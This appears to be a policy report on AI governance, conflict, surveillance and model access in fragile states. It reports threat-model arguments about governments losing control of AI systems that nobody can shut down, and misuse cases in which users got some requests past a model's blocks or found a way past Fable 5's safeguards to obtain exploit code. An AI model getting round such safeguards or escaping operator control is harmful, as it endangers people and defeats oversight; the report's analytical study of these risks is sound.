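Procurement rules don't stop officials from pasting case files into free chatbots. In the World Bank's survey, no low-income government gave its civil servants enterprise licences, which provide paid access that an employer can control. Another study, of 32,000 employees in 47 countries, found that almost half had uploaded their organisations' sensitive information to public AI tools. Most of those employees probably weren't civil servants, but a tax office has more sensitive files than most employers.

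A ban would be hard to enforce, and the Bank reports that repeated on-screen warnings have little effect because people stop noticing them. It suggests that governments first find out what officials already use AI for. A ministry could survey its staff anonymously, provide one approved tool for the most common tasks, and list a few kinds of document that nobody may upload. This requires no new regulator, though somebody has to pay for the tool.

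#### Judges and chatbots

Courts are a difficult case because they are supposed to correct others' mistakes. A UNESCO survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries in late 2023 found that 44 percent had used AI in their work, while only 9 percent had received any guidance on it. The survey is three years old and provides little evidence about fragile states in particular.

Walsh and de Klerk Wolters fill some of this gap with more than thirty interviews and a literature review. They find that AI has reached the justice systems of even the fragile countries with the fewest resources, sometimes as unregulated informal tools. People use it to look up the law, draft documents and digitise files. Where conditions are better, courts also use it to transcribe hearings and sort cases.

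AI could save courts a lot of time. A tool at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court takes five seconds to check whether an appeal raises an issue of general importance, which used to take an official 40 minutes. But Brazil first had to convert its scanned documents into machine-readable text. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters find little hard evidence on whether AI makes courts more effective or more trusted in fragile countries. They recommend small steps and insist that courts be able to explain any result that AI helped to produce. They also note that rejecting AI has drawbacks when people wait years for a hearing.

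A data-protection authority usually can't supervise judges without threatening their independence, so the judiciary has to supervise itself. In August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court set out principles for judges who use generative AI, including being open about its use and checking its output. The body that administers the courts then issued guidelines. A chief justice in a much weaker state could issue a page of similar rules at almost no cost. The rules would protect fewer people there, because an invented precedent does the most damage when the losing side has no lawyer to spot it and an appeal takes years.

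### Sharing regulators or relying on foreign ones

A country with too few experts can share them with its neighbours. Since 2013, medicines regulators in southern Africa, including Zimbabwe's, have assessed new drugs together, and each then decides whether to approve them in its own country. AI regulators could test products the same way, since neighbouring governments often buy from the same few companies. Some practical help already exists, such as the *AI Playbook for Small States* from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, which lists Libya, Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste among the countries involved. But most regional cooperation on AI so far consists of declarations. In April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed one that calls for safeguards but is largely non-binding.

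Pooling would help most with testing and investigation. It could also help with enforcement, since Meta would find it harder to leave all of West Africa than to leave Benin. Each national regulator would still make the final decision for its country and answer to its citizens for it.

A shared AI regulator can help a country only while that country remains a member, and the countries that need it most could leave. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all on the World Bank's last list of fragile states, left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025. They also left its court, where individuals could bring human-rights cases against their own governments. Each country should therefore keep copies of the regulator's test results and train at least a few of its own people to use them.

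Regulatory reliance, in which a regulator uses another authority's assessment instead of its own, requires even fewer staff. Many small countries already approve medicines based on European or American assessments. Regulators have less to rely on for AI. The European Union, which has the most comprehensive AI law, has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into other products.

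Foreign assessments are also more useful for some products than for others. A drug has much the same effect in Berlin and Bangui, and software that reads chest X-rays might work similarly in both cities if the machines are alike. Software that ranks households by poverty has to be accurate for the local population, so a European certificate is almost no evidence that it will work elsewhere. Weak regulators could sensibly rely on foreign tests of a product's security and of some medical functions, and concentrate their own effort on systems that evaluate their citizens.

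The foreign authority is not accountable to citizens of the countries that rely on its approvals. A patient harmed in Bangui can complain only to her own regulator, which may not know how the foreign experts reached their decision. The foreign authority may also withdraw its approval, and if nobody in Bangui notices, doctors there will go on using the product. A simple rule could prevent this by making local approval lapse automatically when the original does.

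### Donors as regulators

Donors pay for many of the public systems in fragile countries and can withhold the next payment, which gives them leverage that many regulators lack. Their conditions could therefore matter more than national law. They can require a register, an independent test and a complaints office, and hire people to check that these exist.

They don't always use this power well. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026), by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, concludes that humanitarian procurement is becoming more burdensome without becoming smarter or safer. Long forms mostly favour the companies that can afford to fill them in.

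Donors may also measure the wrong thing. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines a national cybersecurity scoring system that assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. The scores influence where hundreds of millions of dollars in aid go. They come mainly from workshops with officials, companies and civil-society groups. These workshops can show that a country has a law and an awareness campaign, but not whether households can use either.

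Albayaydh and Flechais draw on fieldwork in Jordan, a stable country with a data-protection law. They describe a domestic worker who may not know that the living-room camera sends pictures to somebody's phone, and who could not name an authority to complain to. The example is a composite, but studies of homes in Kenya and China found similar problems. Albayaydh and Flechais propose adding a few cheap household-level measures to the score. A donor funding an AI benefits system could do something similar by asking 100 applicants where they would go if the system refused them.

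A donor agency answers mainly to its own government, and the World Bank to its member countries, which provide the money. People who believe a Bank project has harmed them can complain to its Inspection Panel, which examines whether the Bank followed its own policies but can't order compensation. Most foreign companies offer less than this, but a widow who has lost her grain ration is unlikely to use the panel.

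The greatest weakness of donor oversight is that donors leave. When the Afghan government fell in August 2021, the Taliban took control of databases that foreign donors and armies had left behind, which held the fingerprints and iris scans of many Afghans, including former soldiers. Those were ordinary databases, but an AI system built on such data would pose the same danger. Funding can also end without a war, as the cuts of 2025 showed. A donor should therefore set aside money at the start for handing the system over or shutting it down, and decide then which records will need to be destroyed.

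### Standards and company rules

Voluntary standards remain useful after an auditor leaves, more so than any other substitute, because the ministry still has the document and can copy the requirements into its contracts. Standards also save work by explaining how to carry out an impact assessment or manage risks. But no one has to follow them, and a company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, who has little reason to listen to someone the software has harmed. Only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries.

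Texas lets companies defend themselves against legal liability by showing that they follow a recognised AI framework. A weak state would be unwise to copy that, because it would give up the right to sue in exchange for a certificate it couldn't check.

Developers of frontier models can do some things that no outside regulator can. They publish rules that ban uses such as fraud, look for violations in the traffic on their servers, and can close an account in minutes, all at no cost to the host country. In principle, a developer could even tell a government which of its ministries use a model, if the government doesn't know.

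A developer sees the requests made to its model but not their consequences. If a ministry asks a model to match the names of dead husbands against a list of restaurant owners, the request looks harmless. A widow who loses her grain as a result has no account with the developer and no contract to enforce. The company answers to its customers, its shareholders and the government of its home country. The World Bank reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has acknowledged that AI companies face incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing".

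When a developer stops offering its service in a country, it also stops monitoring how the service is used there. A ministry that used it may then switch to an open-weight model on its own computers, where no outsider monitors its use. Company rules are therefore a poor way to protect citizens from their own government's mistakes, though they are a useful additional safeguard against criminals.

### Welfare algorithms after a war

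These weaknesses matter especially after a war, when a government is trying to regain people's trust. *Beyond the Battlefield*, a 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, argues that governments have paid too little attention to civilian AI in countries recovering from war. UN resolutions and other declarations increasingly call for human responsibility over military AI. Software that decides who gets welfare can also do serious harm, but it has attracted much less concern.

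Its main example is Colombia, where the 2016 peace agreement promised rural development and help for victims of the war. The government allocates much of its social assistance through a scoring system called Sisbén. Earlier versions relied mostly on visible living conditions, which surveyors recorded on home visits. The current version, Sisbén IV, also relies on inferences from data such as credit histories, loans and phone records.

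Families can formally appeal, but the change makes appeals harder to win. A family that could once show that its floor was made of earth now can't easily dispute a prediction about its income, because it doesn't know which loan or phone bill raised its score. Just Security argues that people may lose faith in the peace process if they can't understand or challenge such decisions.

The government had a reason for secrecy, since people were manipulating the scores. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that when local officials learned the original formula in the late 1990s, a suspicious number of households began scoring just under the limit for aid. The pattern was stronger where mayoral elections were close and weaker where more people read newspapers. So officials were a large part of the problem, and public scrutiny seems to have restrained them. This weakens the case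 for hiding the system from families and journalists.

The system also has the advantage of speed. During the pandemic, Colombia used its combined data to find poor households and send them emergency cash quickly. Just Security gives no figures on how many families Sisbén IV misclassifies, or on whether its secrecy has reduced support for the peace agreement, so the political damage is plausible but unmeasured.

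Colombia also has a stronger state than most countries leaving a war, with courts that can overrule the government. In South Sudan or Sudan, one side of the conflict might control the register, and its enemies would have good reason to distrust a low score even if the software were accurate. Such a government could keep the formula secret but show each family the facts it holds about them and let them correct any errors. People from outside the ministry, including some whom the former rebels trust, could hear appeals in the villages. The best time to agree on these arrangements is during the peace talks, while both sides still have something to bargain with.

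## How AI affects war, repression and public order in fragile states

Many fragile countries have no peace agreement to protect. In Sudan, Mali and Yemen, armies, armed groups or their foreign backers already use AI, mainly to write propaganda and software. The evidence is far weaker for the much larger dangers that some researchers fear, such as a terrorist attack that kills thousands or an AI system that nobody can switch off.

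### Can small wars create global dangers?

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers, because a war between nuclear-armed states could kill the most people. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether this neglects civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts. The usual assumption is that such wars matter far less as a source of global catastrophe. Their alternative is that these wars are at least a tenth as important. They examine three hypotheses about what more of these wars would do:

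- make war between great powers more likely
- increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism
- increase the expected harm from loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that their operators can't predict or stop

They set out a chain of causes for each hypothesis. They break the first two chains into factors that multiply together, then judge from history and earlier studies whether each factor is likely to rise. They borrow a scale from British intelligence on which "likely or probable" means 55 to 75 percent and "a realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent. The percentages are the chances that a factor rises at all, so a "highly likely" increase could still be tiny.

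Kempkey and colleagues think the evidence is strongest for the first hypothesis. At least six outside states, including the United Arab Emirates, have supported one side or the other in Sudan, and a Russian naval base at Port Sudan could put Russian and American warships close together in the Red Sea. But dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led the superpowers to fight each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders then had hours to make decisions and trusted ways to talk to each other, and that AI could take away both. They call an increase through proxy wars only "somewhat likely", a phrase that isn't on the British scale, and accept that it may be small.

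They judge the second hypothesis "likely or probable" and call the third the most speculative. Everything they say about AI depends on local governments and armed groups obtaining highly capable systems, and they don't predict when this will happen. They also don't estimate the risk from great-power war, so they can't show that smaller wars reach a tenth of it. They conclude that the question deserves more research, which is a fair conclusion from this evidence.

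### Attempts, successes and severity

For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The figures below are invented.

| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks per year | 2 | 4 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 25% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 50 | 80 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 80 |

Each factor is at most two and a half times as high in the weak state, but the factors multiply, so expected deaths are eight times as high. If AI raised the success rate by a fifth in both countries, it would cause 2 more deaths a year in the strong state and 16 more in the weak one.

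A weak state can raise all three factors. Armed groups find it easier to recruit and train where the government doesn't control its territory, so there are more attempts. Poorly staffed police stop fewer of them. Attacks are more severe if the wounded can't reach a hospital, although an attack planned in a weak state may take place in a strong one with good hospitals. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that 98 percent of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict, where attacks are five to six times as deadly as elsewhere. But nearly all of these are ordinary attacks, which may be a poor guide to catastrophic ones.

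They consider three ways in which war and AI together could change the factors in future.

| Route | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to cooperate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

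On the British scale, a "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not, so by these ratings no single route is likely to make attacks more severe.

The first route already exists, but so far it has spread human skill rather than AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before any reports of cartel members going to Ukraine for training. On the second route, several plotters used AI in 2025, but there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective. They still had to obtain materials and avoid detection. Many armed groups also depend on local people for recruits and money, which gives them a reason to avoid mass killing.

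### Handing authority to AI in a long war

The third hypothesis is the most closely tied to weak states. A long war leaves a government with fewer officials, because some flee, some die and the army recruits others. The government might then use AI to sort intelligence, allocate supplies or coordinate its offices, at first with an official approving each decision. As the war continues, it needs that official elsewhere, so it lets the system act alone. If the system has aims its operators didn't intend, it now has more information and power, and fewer people are watching it.

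Kempkey and colleagues add that such a system would be hard to stop. Outsiders might not learn what was happening in a war zone, or might blame the wrong cause. Even if they understood the problem, perhaps nobody would have both the legal authority to shut the system down and safe access to the building it ran in.

They also give the main counterargument, that AI could strengthen a government at war by improving its records, helping its offices coordinate and reducing corruption. The effect would depend largely on whether AI helped officials supervise or replaced them. Commanders might also be more cautious about using AI in wartime, since an unreliable system could lose them a battle.

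The point about stronger administration seems less speculative than Kempkey and colleagues' own argument, although they consider it even more so. There is already some evidence that AI can help governments in peacetime, such as the software that improved the supply of medicines in Sierra Leone, whereas no government is known to have lost control of an AI system because of a war. Many fragile states also have little for AI to take over. A ministry with paper files and four hours of power a day can't hand its decisions to software, even if it is short of staff.

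Security services are the likely exception, because rulers tend to give them the best equipment and the least oversight. If this danger appears in a fragile state, it will probably appear in those services first.

### Drones in Sudan, and AI in Ukraine and Yemen

Drones have become an important part of the war in Sudan. In August 2026 the army said it had shot down two long-range drones belonging to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting, according to Radio Dabanga's *‘SAF shoots down two RSF long-range drones in North Kordofan’* (2026). Two months earlier the UN's human rights chief had condemned the worsening violence, according to Radio Dabanga's *UN Human Rights Council* (2026), whose headline blamed drones and sexual violence.

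A person can fly a drone without AI by steering it remotely or setting its destination before takeoff. Drones use AI when software interprets what the camera sees or coordinates several aircraft. Sudanese forces may use such software, but reports of long-range drones aren't evidence that they do.

The evidence from Ukraine is much better. Kempkey and colleagues describe a Ukrainian system that scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 possible Russian targets a week. Some units have drones that coordinate after a person has chosen the target, but nobody has yet observed swarms that choose targets without human input. Ukraine was on the World Bank's last list of fragile states, but it has far more engineers, factories and foreign help than Sudan, so its methods may take years to spread there.

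A case in Yemen shows that people in a very weak state can get hold of capable AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used the company's model, Claude, in place of software engineers on a weapons programme. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests but missed others. A field test seems to have failed, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had produced a working weapon. But by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built some tools that didn't need Claude.

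Armed groups can already meet part of the condition that Kempkey and colleagues set. The failed test suggests that access to a good model is not enough to make a weapon work.

### Propaganda on every side

There is much stronger evidence that people use AI for wartime propaganda, as every side does in Mali. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), an article by Radio France Internationale, describes a study by the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar. JNIM, a jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda, has made fairly basic posters with AI. Supporters of Tuareg independence invented a realistic fighter called Azzghim, and depictions of his attacks on Russian forces spread widely online. The most advanced user is Africa Corps, the Russian force that supports Mali's military government, which makes fake videos and generates comments on social media. Some of the pro-government content the institute found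 drew nearly five million views.

The Russian campaigns began long before this technology. Researchers have counted 19 of them in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2018. Bakary Sambe, the institute's director, says that AI amplifies existing divisions rather than creating new ones. He worries most that JNIM, which is still only experimenting with AI, could use it to recruit in about 15 languages, with a different message for each audience and spoken versions for people who can't read.

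The best-documented use of AI in Sudan's war was aimed at foreigners. Anthropic found that one user had borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and written testimony for two people to give in its name to the UN Human Rights Council. The same user ran about 300 fake social media accounts and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates over Sudan. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reported that Anthropic linked the operation "with high confidence" to Emirati officials. What the operation achieved is less clear. Anthropic writes in one part of its report that someone delivered the testimony in a live session, but in its account of the case it writes that it can't confirm this.

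Fake accounts don't require AI either. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* (2026) examines such accounts and bots in the same war, and a bot can be a simple program that reposts whatever its owner chooses.

#### Who hears it

AI makes propaganda easier to produce, but producers still need an audience. In one case from Anthropic's report, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, aimed at readers on six continents, with at least 8,913 articles. Of these, 318 were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and mostly favourable to its government. Hardly anyone seems to have read them. In another case, in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write material for a single radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it every day. Anthropic rated the radio operation two levels higher on a scale of how far propaganda spreads.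 Where few people are online, a trusted radio station may be more useful for spreading propaganda than 70 websites.

The radio operator's case also shows how propaganda can lead to violence. He asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he switched to quoting anonymous sources. He also produced forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. In a country with several armed forces and poor communications, a false order could get people killed before anybody checked it.

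Anthropic can study only people who used its own product, and it often bans them before they find an audience, so it may underestimate how far such material spreads. In a survey that Kempkey and colleagues cite, 75 percent of UN peacekeepers said that disinformation affected their safety. The survey dates from 2023 or earlier and doesn't separate AI-generated disinformation from other kinds.

### A surveillance system built by one consultant

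Mali's intelligence service has gone further than Uganda's police did with Huawei, and with far less outside help. According to Anthropic, a single consultant, probably based in the capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering all three of the country's mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can compile a file on the owner of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and Anthropic found that the consultant had designed the system to bypass that requirement.

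Anthropic banned the consultant, but the service could still use the platform, which runs on its own computers with a different model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) notes that none of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report, including this one, involved the company's most powerful models. Withholding the newest models from Mali would therefore have made little difference.

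Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but isn't fundamentally changing whom governments target. In a weak state, however, the expense of surveillance protects people. Suppose an intelligence service has 20 analysts who each need two days to compile a file. In a year of 250 eight-hour working days, they can investigate 2,500 people. If software cuts the work to an hour, they can investigate 40,000. The service would still need police officers to arrest people and prisons to hold them, but it could choose its victims from a much longer list. In China, a far stronger state, one religious affairs office that once had many teams of analysts now produces thousands of investigations a month with a single team and an AI assistant.

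*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the falling cost of AI is spreading repression to governments with less capacity. Its index of digital repression covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation. The worldwide average on the index rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91.

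The rise in the average is worrying, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. A government can shut down the internet without AI by telephoning the network operators. Feldstein and Joshi are probably right about surveillance, and the example of Mali supports their point, but an index that combines all four kinds of repression can't confirm it.

#### Citizens and their phones

Feldstein and Joshi also argue that the same technologies help people to resist. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters organised through smartphones and social media and forced their leaders from office. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and got round state-controlled media, which helped to vote out a powerful prime minister. None of these countries was on the World Bank's last list of fragile states. The examples also mostly involve phones and social media, so they are better evidence for the power of digital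 communication than for that of AI.

AI could still help journalists find suspicious contracts among thousands of leaked ones, and help activists translate testimony into languages that foreign courts use. But only the government can order a phone company to hand over everyone's records or cut the connection the activists depend on.

Opponents of a government can also use AI to deceive. After the uprising in Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to invent news in support of the Awami League, the party that had lost power. Anthropic found that he wanted to reach rural supporters with limited literacy, and that he had written "no one knows the news is fake". There was no proof that the party had asked him to.

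### Records that outlive a government

The biometric records that the Taliban captured in Afghanistan in 2021 show that a database's purpose, however legitimate, does little to protect the people in it. One of the systems was a US-funded payroll for the army and police, with roughly half a million records. Commanders had been collecting salaries for soldiers who didn't exist, and fingerprints made this harder.

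The records also included the names of soldiers' fathers and grandfathers, and of the local elders who had vouched for them. Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 of the danger this created after the government fell, when payroll records could help the Taliban identify people they might want to punish, along with their relatives. There is little public evidence of how often the Taliban have used the records, and they could also consult informers, neighbours and paper files.

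Misusing this database did not require AI, but AI makes such records easier to exploit. Software can match a face in a crowd to an old photograph, or link databases that spell the same name differently. Mali may be an example. It began its biometric civil registry well before soldiers seized power in 2020. Anthropic found that the new surveillance platform can match people against that registry, so data that Malians gave to a civilian government can now help a military government identify them.

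Governments can reduce the danger by collecting less data, but they can't collect none, because a payroll without checks invites theft. The Afghan payroll needed fingerprints to detect the same man enrolling twice, but it didn't need his grandfather's name. Before paying for a database, a donor could ask what an enemy of the people in it would do with each field. Afghanistan's government collapsed within days, so a plan to delete records in an emergency can't depend on officials who will be trying to escape.

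### Peace-building with AI

Peace-builders use AI mainly to consult large numbers of people, help opponents find common ground and predict violence. There is evidence that these uses are feasible, but almost none that they have prevented or ended a war.

The UN's mission in Libya used AI in 2020 and 2021 to hold online discussions with about 1,000 people at a time. Participants answered questions in their own words, and software grouped the answers and showed how many others agreed. Mediators could then hear from people who would never be invited to a peace conference, though not from those without an internet connection. But the elections planned for December 2021 didn't take place, and no one can tell whether the peace talks would have gone worse without the software.

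In the best experiment on finding common ground, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups in Britain to discuss divisive political questions. An AI system and a human mediator then each wrote statements that the group might support. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professional diplomats, and the groups had much less to lose than Sudanese commanders would if they gave up their weapons.

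Conflict forecasting has a longer record. Models are quite good at predicting that existing violence will continue, but much worse at predicting new wars, which the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the hard problem of conflict prediction. One reason is that new wars are rare. Suppose fighting will break out in 4 of 200 peaceful districts next year. A model that detects 3 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest will issue about 23 warnings, of which 20 are false. Such warnings could still be useful for cheap and harmless responses, such as sending a mediator or moving food supplies closer, but they would not justify sending in the army.

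A government could also use a forecast to decide which districts to repress. The World Bank keeps its list of at-risk countries confidential for fear of making matters worse, but this also means the people who live there get no warning. A reasonable compromise would be to share district forecasts with aid agencies and local mediators first, and to record what they did with each warning. After a few years, these records would show whether the warnings had led anybody to act in time, which is the evidence peace-builders most lack.

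## Who can grant or withdraw access to frontier models

Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform, and it could just as easily ban a Malian hospital. Other companies and governments can also block access. A clinic in Bamako can use a frontier model only if a data centre abroad has chips, a cloud company runs them, the developer accepts the clinic as a customer, banks pass on its payment, and Malian networks carry the traffic.

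### Five points of control

| Point of control | Who holds it | What a fragile state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few manufacturers, and the US government through export licences | Apply for a licence |
| Cloud | Mostly American and Chinese companies, and their governments | Rent from more than one |
| Model access | The developer and its home government | Ask, or use another model |
| Payment | Card companies and foreign banks | Repair its own banks |
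| National networks | The state and the telecoms companies it licenses | Allow or block the traffic |

A fragile state fully controls only the last point. Its government can cut people off from a frontier model on its own, but needs a great deal of help from others to connect them.

The first two points are highly concentrated. In a 2026 essay for institutions in Central Asia, Okhodjaev cites a Federal Reserve comparison in which the United States has about 74 percent of AI supercomputer capacity, China 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain.

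American rules on chips have also become harder to predict. In January 2025 the US government published a framework that sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips and model weights. It withdrew the framework in May, before companies had to comply, and has since made decisions case by case. Okhodjaev argues that a published rule, even an unequal one, at least gave governments something to argue with. Losing that rule matters more for weak states, because bargaining privately requires diplomats and something to offer.

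Payment problems can exclude people even in countries that a developer serves. All three leading American developers list Lebanon as a supported country, but a Lebanese firm may have no bank that can send the money. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* also warns that the company blocks customers who use a payment method from a country it doesn't support.

### What the developers' country lists leave out

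OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve. The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, Google's list for Gemini developers, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* with the 38 countries and territories on the World Bank's last single list of fragile states.

| Service and date of list | Fragile states served | Fragile states left out |
|---|---|---|
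| ChatGPT, June 2026 | 36 | Syria, Venezuela |
| Gemini for developers, June 2026 | 35 | Afghanistan, Myanmar, Syria |
| Claude, April 2026 | 24 | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Yemen |

The 14 countries missing from Anthropic's list have a combined population of more than half a billion. War seems to matter more than weak institutions, since the list leaves out 11 of the 21 countries the World Bank classed as in conflict but only 3 of the other 17. OpenAI's list includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the Russian-occupied regions under US sanctions.

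OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American companies and have to obey the same sanctions, so the law can't be the main reason why the first two serve Sudan, Yemen and Ethiopia and Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic explains its exclusions in general terms, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the places it excludes, so a developer in Caracas has to notice that Venezuela is missing from the list of supported countries and guess why.

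Mali and Yemen are not on Anthropic's list of supported countries, but its restrictions didn't keep out the consultant in Mali or the weapons group in northern Yemen. They may have deterred others, though nobody can count how many. A charity hospital in Bamako will probably obey the terms of service, while an intelligence service won't, so much of the burden falls on people who were never a danger.

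A company can also be denied access because of who owns it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any business more than 50 percent owned by companies based in places Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the business operates. Anthropic's stated concern was China, but the rule as written would also cover a software firm in Nairobi majority-owned by a company based in Addis Ababa.

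OpenAI warns that people who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while they travel in an unsupported one. Staff at an aid agency that relies on ChatGPT in Amman could therefore lose access when they travel to Damascus.

### Sanctions, company choice and blocking by the state

People who can't open a chatbot usually see only an error message, but who can restore access depends on the cause. If US law forbids the service, only the US government can change that. If the company has chosen not to offer it in their country, customers can try to persuade the company. If their own government has ordered telecoms companies to block the site, they can challenge the block through local politics or the courts.

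Comparing developers helps explain why a model is unavailable in a country. If every American developer withholds service, the law is a likely reason. If one does while others serve the country, the reason is probably that company's own policy. Tests run inside the country can detect blocking by the state.

Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) collects such tests from 74 countries over two weeks in April. It found complete blocking of ChatGPT only in China. It also found signs of partial blocking of one service each in Nigeria and Iraq, but the samples were very small. The same method detected "interference" in Britain, Canada and the United States, so its weaker signals probably reflect ordinary connection failures. Voidly sells privacy software, so it stands to gain if people worry about censorship.

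The tests also can't detect a developer's refusal to serve a country. A site that loads normally counts as accessible even if the company won't let anyone there open an account, so a censorship map can show no restrictions in a country that a developer has excluded. For most fragile states, the published lists are better evidence about access than network tests.

### Syria after the sanctions

People in Syria still could not access AI services long after they heard that sanctions had ended. The United States had put the country on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in December 1979. عمر البيك (2026) points out in *هل ينهي رفع التصنيف مشكلة الحجب الرقمي؟* that this was nine years before anyone proposed the web.

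After Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, Washington removed the restrictions in stages. In January 2025 the Treasury issued a licence, which Access Now criticised for not mentioning internet services or digital tools. The digital-rights group EFF said a second licence, issued on May 23, effectively allowed technology companies to serve Syrians. The Treasury then removed its comprehensive sanctions. But in October, Goodwin's *Syria Sanctions Subside; Software, Cloud Service, and Other Export Concerns Remain* (2025) warned that other rules still restricted some cloud services and software.

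Those rules came mainly from the Commerce Department, whose export controls restrict the technology that companies can send to a country. The Treasury's sanctions, which restrict dealings with a country, are separate. Export controls could therefore still block a Syrian programmer's access after sanctions had ended.

On August 24, 2026, the United States took Syria off the terrorism list. *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (Dalatey, 2026) reports that the Syrian government called the listing the last major impediment to investment. Sixteen days later, Syria's communications ministry announced that people could use Gemini directly, according to the state news agency's *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN* (Deeb, 2026). This was more than 15 months after the second Treasury licence, so the terrorism listing was probably the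 main obstacle for Google, though the company must have started preparing before the delisting.

Syria's communications minister, Abdulsalam Haykal, said Google services are returning one at a time because each needs its own legal approvals, then technical changes, testing and a gradual launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Google services start resuming in Syria after years-long ban*. He added that 40 Syrians who work at Google had helped speed this up. The Central African Republic is unlikely to have as many citizens at Google who could help in this way.

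Other companies have moved more slowly or said less. In September some Syrians regained access to the Microsoft Store while others still could not use it, and Microsoft gave no explanation. The Media Line cautioned that separate restrictions might still apply to payments and cloud products. The state news agency SANA reported that in October the minister was still discussing legal and procedural obstacles with the computer maker Dell.

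ChatGPT and Claude are the main gaps in Syria's access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of supported countries left Syria out in spring 2026, before the delisting, and neither company appears to have announced a change since. On OpenAI's public forum, *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria* cited the end of the US embargo and asked for a review. Another user asked in *OpenAI availability in Syria* why the company was "still blocking devs". The replies guessed at compliance and infrastructure reasons, and none was an official answer.

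Caution can be rational for a company even when it hurts the country. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects to earn $500,000 a year in Syria and sees a 1 percent chance of a $100 million penalty for misreading the rules. The expected penalty is $1 million, twice the earnings, so the company stays out even though its lawyers are 99 percent sure it could legally enter. In a rich country with the same legal doubt, it might earn $50 million and would enter. This suggests that small, poor markets will be the last to benefit when sanctions end. A written assurance from the US government would cost very little and could remove most of the doubt.

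### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations received it for defensive security work.

The US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), so it applied to a Nigerian engineer in San Francisco but not to an American in Lagos. It made no exemption for allies, and could stop Anthropic's staff in Britain and Canada from using the company's own models (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

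Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

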